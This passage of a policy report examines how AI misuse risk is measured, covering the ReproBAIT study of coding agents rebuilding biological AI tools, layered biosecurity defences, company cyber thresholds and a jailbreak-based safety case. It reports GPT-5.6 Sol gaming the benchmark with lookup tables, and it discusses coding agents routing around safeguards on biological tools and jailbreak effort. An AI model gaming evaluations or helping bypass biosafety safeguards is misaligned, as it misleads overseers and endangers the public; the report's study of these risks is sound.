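AISI and SecureBio built a test of that condition, which AISI introduces in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the abstract or full text of a paper describing a biological AI tool, along with training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. The agents had to build and train a working version of the tool. The team then compared its score with the original's on one measure,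 where 100% meant that the agent had matched the original.

| Tool | What the team measured | Best score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | Share of outputs that are valid molecules | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Match with natural sequences | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Share of structures that pass a design check | 60.0%, excluding lookup tables | $31.24 |

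Scores above 100% don't mean that the agents built better tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues explain that the agents optimised for one measure, which the original developers had no reason to do. The researchers count no attempt on RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, as a clear success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 105.3% by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a tool that designs structures. Claude Opus 5's best runs produced almost only one type of structure, which may pass the check more easily.

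For the two simpler tools, withholding details gave little protection. On ProteinMPNN, agents that saw only the abstract averaged 84.5%, compared with 92.2% for those that saw the paper. On the closed-source tool, the extra information made almost no difference. Some of the success with ProteinMPNN may come from memory, because its code has been public for years and the models may have seen it in training. An automated check found possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN runs but in only three of the 24 runs on the closed-source tool.

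The closed-source tool is therefore the best evidence about access controls, but it is only one tool, and the least complex of the three. Validity is also weak evidence that a molecule is useful, because it doesn't measure biological effects. The result shows that agents can cheaply rebuild a narrow function of a private tool, but not that they can rebuild a restricted tool well enough to advance a harm pathway.

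Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control over a tool's abilities, and they suggest more work on controlling data. Their test doesn't show whether restricting data would work instead, because all the agents received suitable training data. That probably depends on the tool. The researchers didn't have the exact data behind the closed-source tool, but about a million drug-like molecules they chose themselves were enough. Data on dangerous pathogens may be much harder to replace.

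The team also tried to include Claude Fable 5 in this test, but it refused the task. Measured by refusal rate, that would count as a success for the safeguard, but four other models did the task, including the open-weight Kimi K3. A refusal protects the withheld tool only if every sufficiently capable agent also refuses.

### Defences outside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote their evaluation framework partly for network defenders. They recommend putting new defences at the stages of an attack where AI reduces the resources needed, and having companies' own security testers imitate attackers who use AI at those stages. Their finding about evasion and lasting access implies that defenders should strengthen detection inside the network as well as at its edge. This advice doesn't show where anyone has actually spent money.

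In biology, a pathway to mass harm passes through many organisations besides the AI developer. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends safeguards at the model, such as filters on biological design tools and rewards for people who report weaknesses. It also recommends enforcing existing controls on equipment and materials, checking records before companies synthesise DNA, and improving outbreak surveillance, none of which would change a model's refusal rate.

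The policy research organisation RAND published a plan for such layers in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the plan sets out nine strategies against a range of attackers. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), it covers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic and focuses on preventing a release.

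RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states with research close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but would mostly fail against a state programme. A state is easier to deter because it has more to lose from retaliation. The analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to share warning signs, since a pattern might be visible only when they combine their records.

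The attacker's profile affects how much protection layered safeguards provide. Suppose each of nine layers stops half of all attackers. Only about 0.2% of attackers get past all nine if the layers work independently, but 50% do if every layer stops the same half. Testing each layer separately would show the same 50% rate in both cases. Testing the whole pathway for each type of attacker would distinguish the two cases.

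ScholarPeer reports that the most difficult defences RAND proposes would take more than four years to build and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. A developer can change a filter much sooner, which is a good reason to keep improving refusals while governments and suppliers work on the other defences.

Measuring the whole pathway can also lead a developer to strengthen safeguards in the model itself. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, want benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task. They suggest that developers could use the results to direct further safety training before release, although they think broader measures may still be necessary. The developer would still use refusal training, but would concentrate it on the stages where the model's help matters most.

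### What triggers stronger safeguards

In their published frameworks, leading AI companies name a level of capability or risk at which they will strengthen their safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as of July 2026.

| Threshold | What triggers it | Names a bottleneck | Names end-to-end operations | Names expected harm |
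|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Yes | Yes, as one of two options | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, the model can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No | Yes, as one of two options | No |
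| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No | No | No |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so testers can check them with exploit tests and cyber ranges. A model crosses a threshold by meeting either half of its definition, so it can qualify by being very good at one stage without completing a whole attack. This guards against waiting too long for an end-to-end result. The word "hardened" causes difficulty because the testers of GPT-6 Astra used it for targets of very different strength.

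Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a pathway estimate because it requires evaluators to compare what attackers could do with and without generative AI, and to judge how much extra damage would follow. A capability test alone isn't enough for either. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

An earlier version of Anthropic's framework mentioned attacks such as long chains of new exploits but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities and bans attackers' accounts, but it has no published commitment that a particular cyber result will trigger particular safeguards.

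OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that developers can respond to a capability threshold with more than the removal of knowledge. The company could not rule out Critical capabilities, but the safeguards it described included refusal training and monitoring. It used the threshold to determine how seriously to take the model, and still had to decide where to put its safeguards.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by outcome instead of capability. As Anterola and colleagues summarise the laws, a risk is catastrophic if it materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that New York's law will require the same from January 2027.

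These definitions count harm regardless of where in a pathway someone could have prevented it, so they don't favour refusals over other safeguards. But SB 53 sets its property-damage threshold per incident, and most misuse causes losses below it. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures of $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses across 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about $19,000 per complaint. If a model helped criminals commit a million more frauds of that size, an expected-harm estimate would include the additional losses of about $19 billion, but SB 53 would not count them because no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

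### The same model under different release conditions

An expected-harm threshold has to account for who can use a model and what they can do with it. Anterola and colleagues do this with a multiplier, which they call an exposure scalar:

harm under release condition r = sᵣ × harm under public access through the developer's service

Both harms count only the additional harm that AI causes. The multiplier sᵣ is 1 when the developer offers the model as a public service and below 1 when only approved customers can use it. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into automated attack tools.

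Suppose a model would add $100 million of expected harm a year through a public service. With invented multipliers of 0.2 for release to approved customers only and 3 for open weights, the expected harm would be $20 million and $300 million respectively. If a regulator limited expected harm to $150 million a year, the developer could offer the model as a service but could not publish its weights, even though its capability score would be the same in all three cases.

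The multiplier also helps in judging how much Moonshot's removal of hacking material matters. If harm fell in proportion to the test score, which dropped from 90.5% to 81%, the filtered model would cause about 10% less harm than the unfiltered one under the same release conditions. Releasing the filtered model's weights would then cause more harm than offering the unfiltered model through a public service if the multiplier for open weights were above about 1.12. Harm probably doesn't fall in exact proportion to the score, but a large increase in access easily outweighs a small reduction in capability.

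Anterola and colleagues allow a different multiplier for each pathway in their full equation. This matters because monitoring may hinder an attacker who needs the model for weeks a lot, but one who needs a single answer very little. They present their cyber values as illustrative and say the evidence is weakest for the effect of release conditions. Records of banned accounts could add evidence on this effect, but only for hosted models.

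For biological risks, they found too little evidence to propose any numerical limit. A developer who needs a rule today would have to use a capability threshold for these risks, even if the rule should control expected harm.

### A safety case that uses jailbreak tests

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could connect jailbreak tests to harm. The developer first hires people to try to get past its safeguards and estimates how much effort they need. It then enters that estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage or prevent misuse.

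The attacker's effort links the two measures, because the uplift model uses the time an attacker must work to get enough help as an input. Account bans add to this time because an attacker who loses an account has to get another one. Fixing new jailbreaks quickly after they are published also adds to it.

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 people attempt an attack each year. Each person has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with its full help, so an unprotected model would raise the number of successes per year from 10 to 30.

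| Effort needed to get past the safeguards | People who persist | Expected successes | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
| One hour | 800 | 26 | 16 |
| Five days | 100 | 12 | 2 |

Suppose the developer's limit is five added successes, and safeguards that take five days to defeat meet that limit but safeguards that take an hour don't. The attack success rate with unlimited attempts might be 100% in both cases, since everyone who persists eventually gets through. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep updating their estimate of added successes after release. If a new jailbreak cut the effort from five days to an hour, the developer could then see that the risk had passed the limit and respond before anyone had caused harm.

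The argument depends on the accuracy of the uplift model. People who would spend five days on a jailbreak may also be the most capable attackers. If AI raised those 100 people's chance of success by ten percentage points instead of two, it would add ten successes instead of two, and the risk would exceed the limit under the same safeguards. The hired testers may also be slower or faster than real attackers. These assumptions are at least explicit, so a critic can change one and check whether the conclusion still holds. If a developer publishes only an ASR, readers have to guess them.

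### Objections to pathway targets

AI developers control few of the stages in most harm pathways. They can't install another company's security updates or inspect a DNA supplier's orders, so a pathway estimate may lead to recommendations they can't carry out. They have full control over refusal training, which is a good reason to keep refusal tests. But they can also use a map of the whole pathway to decide which requests to refuse and which accounts to investigate. And they can warn the people who control other stages, as Google did when it told a software maker about a flaw that criminals planned to exploit.

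Attackers also change routes when a safeguard blocks one. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people get around safeguards on biological AI tools by modifying existing tools or building new ones. An evaluator who mapped the pathway before such agents existed might have called access to a tool a chokepoint, and a government might have based policy on that map. Evaluators can reduce this problem by estimating how hard the next-best route would be whenever they credit a safeguard with reducing risk, and by repeating the estimate when a much stronger model comes out. They will still miss routes nobody has thought of. Refusal tests have the same weakness, since they include only prompts somebody wrote.

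Because a pathway estimate counts safeguards outside the model, developers could also use it to excuse weak refusals, arguing that DNA suppliers will catch anyone who misuses the model. A Belfer Center report gives reasons to doubt that argument in the United States, where screening of DNA orders is not mandatory across the whole private market. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of dangerous ones. Multiplying the two figures suggests that screening stops 76% of attackers, but an attacker who can choose the supplier may avoid screening entirely.

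A developer should therefore get credit for someone else's safeguard only to the extent that attackers can't avoid it. Naming the organisation responsible for each safeguard in the estimate would also help, because a developer then couldn't count on a check that nobody has agreed to perform. The same report describes safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary, so shifting responsibility to suppliers could leave neither developers nor suppliers with a firm obligation.

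Finally, people can game any target. A developer can improve its refusal rate by refusing harmless requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup tables got almost perfect scores without doing the assigned task. A developer can game a pathway estimate by choosing favourable values for quantities that nobody has measured. In the safety-case example, assuming that 300 people persist for five days, rather than 100, would triple the added successes from two to six and exceed the limit. A company that wanted to release the model would have a reason to prefer the lower number.

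Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, which outside auditors could check. They point out that companies often use private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Auditors could ask a developer to fix its assumptions before testing and to publish the attack success rate, the capability results and the pathway estimate together. A developer could still influence each result, but it would be harder to improve all three without making misuse more difficult. If the pathway estimate improved while the other two stayed the same, auditors would know to check the assumptions about safeguards outside the model first.
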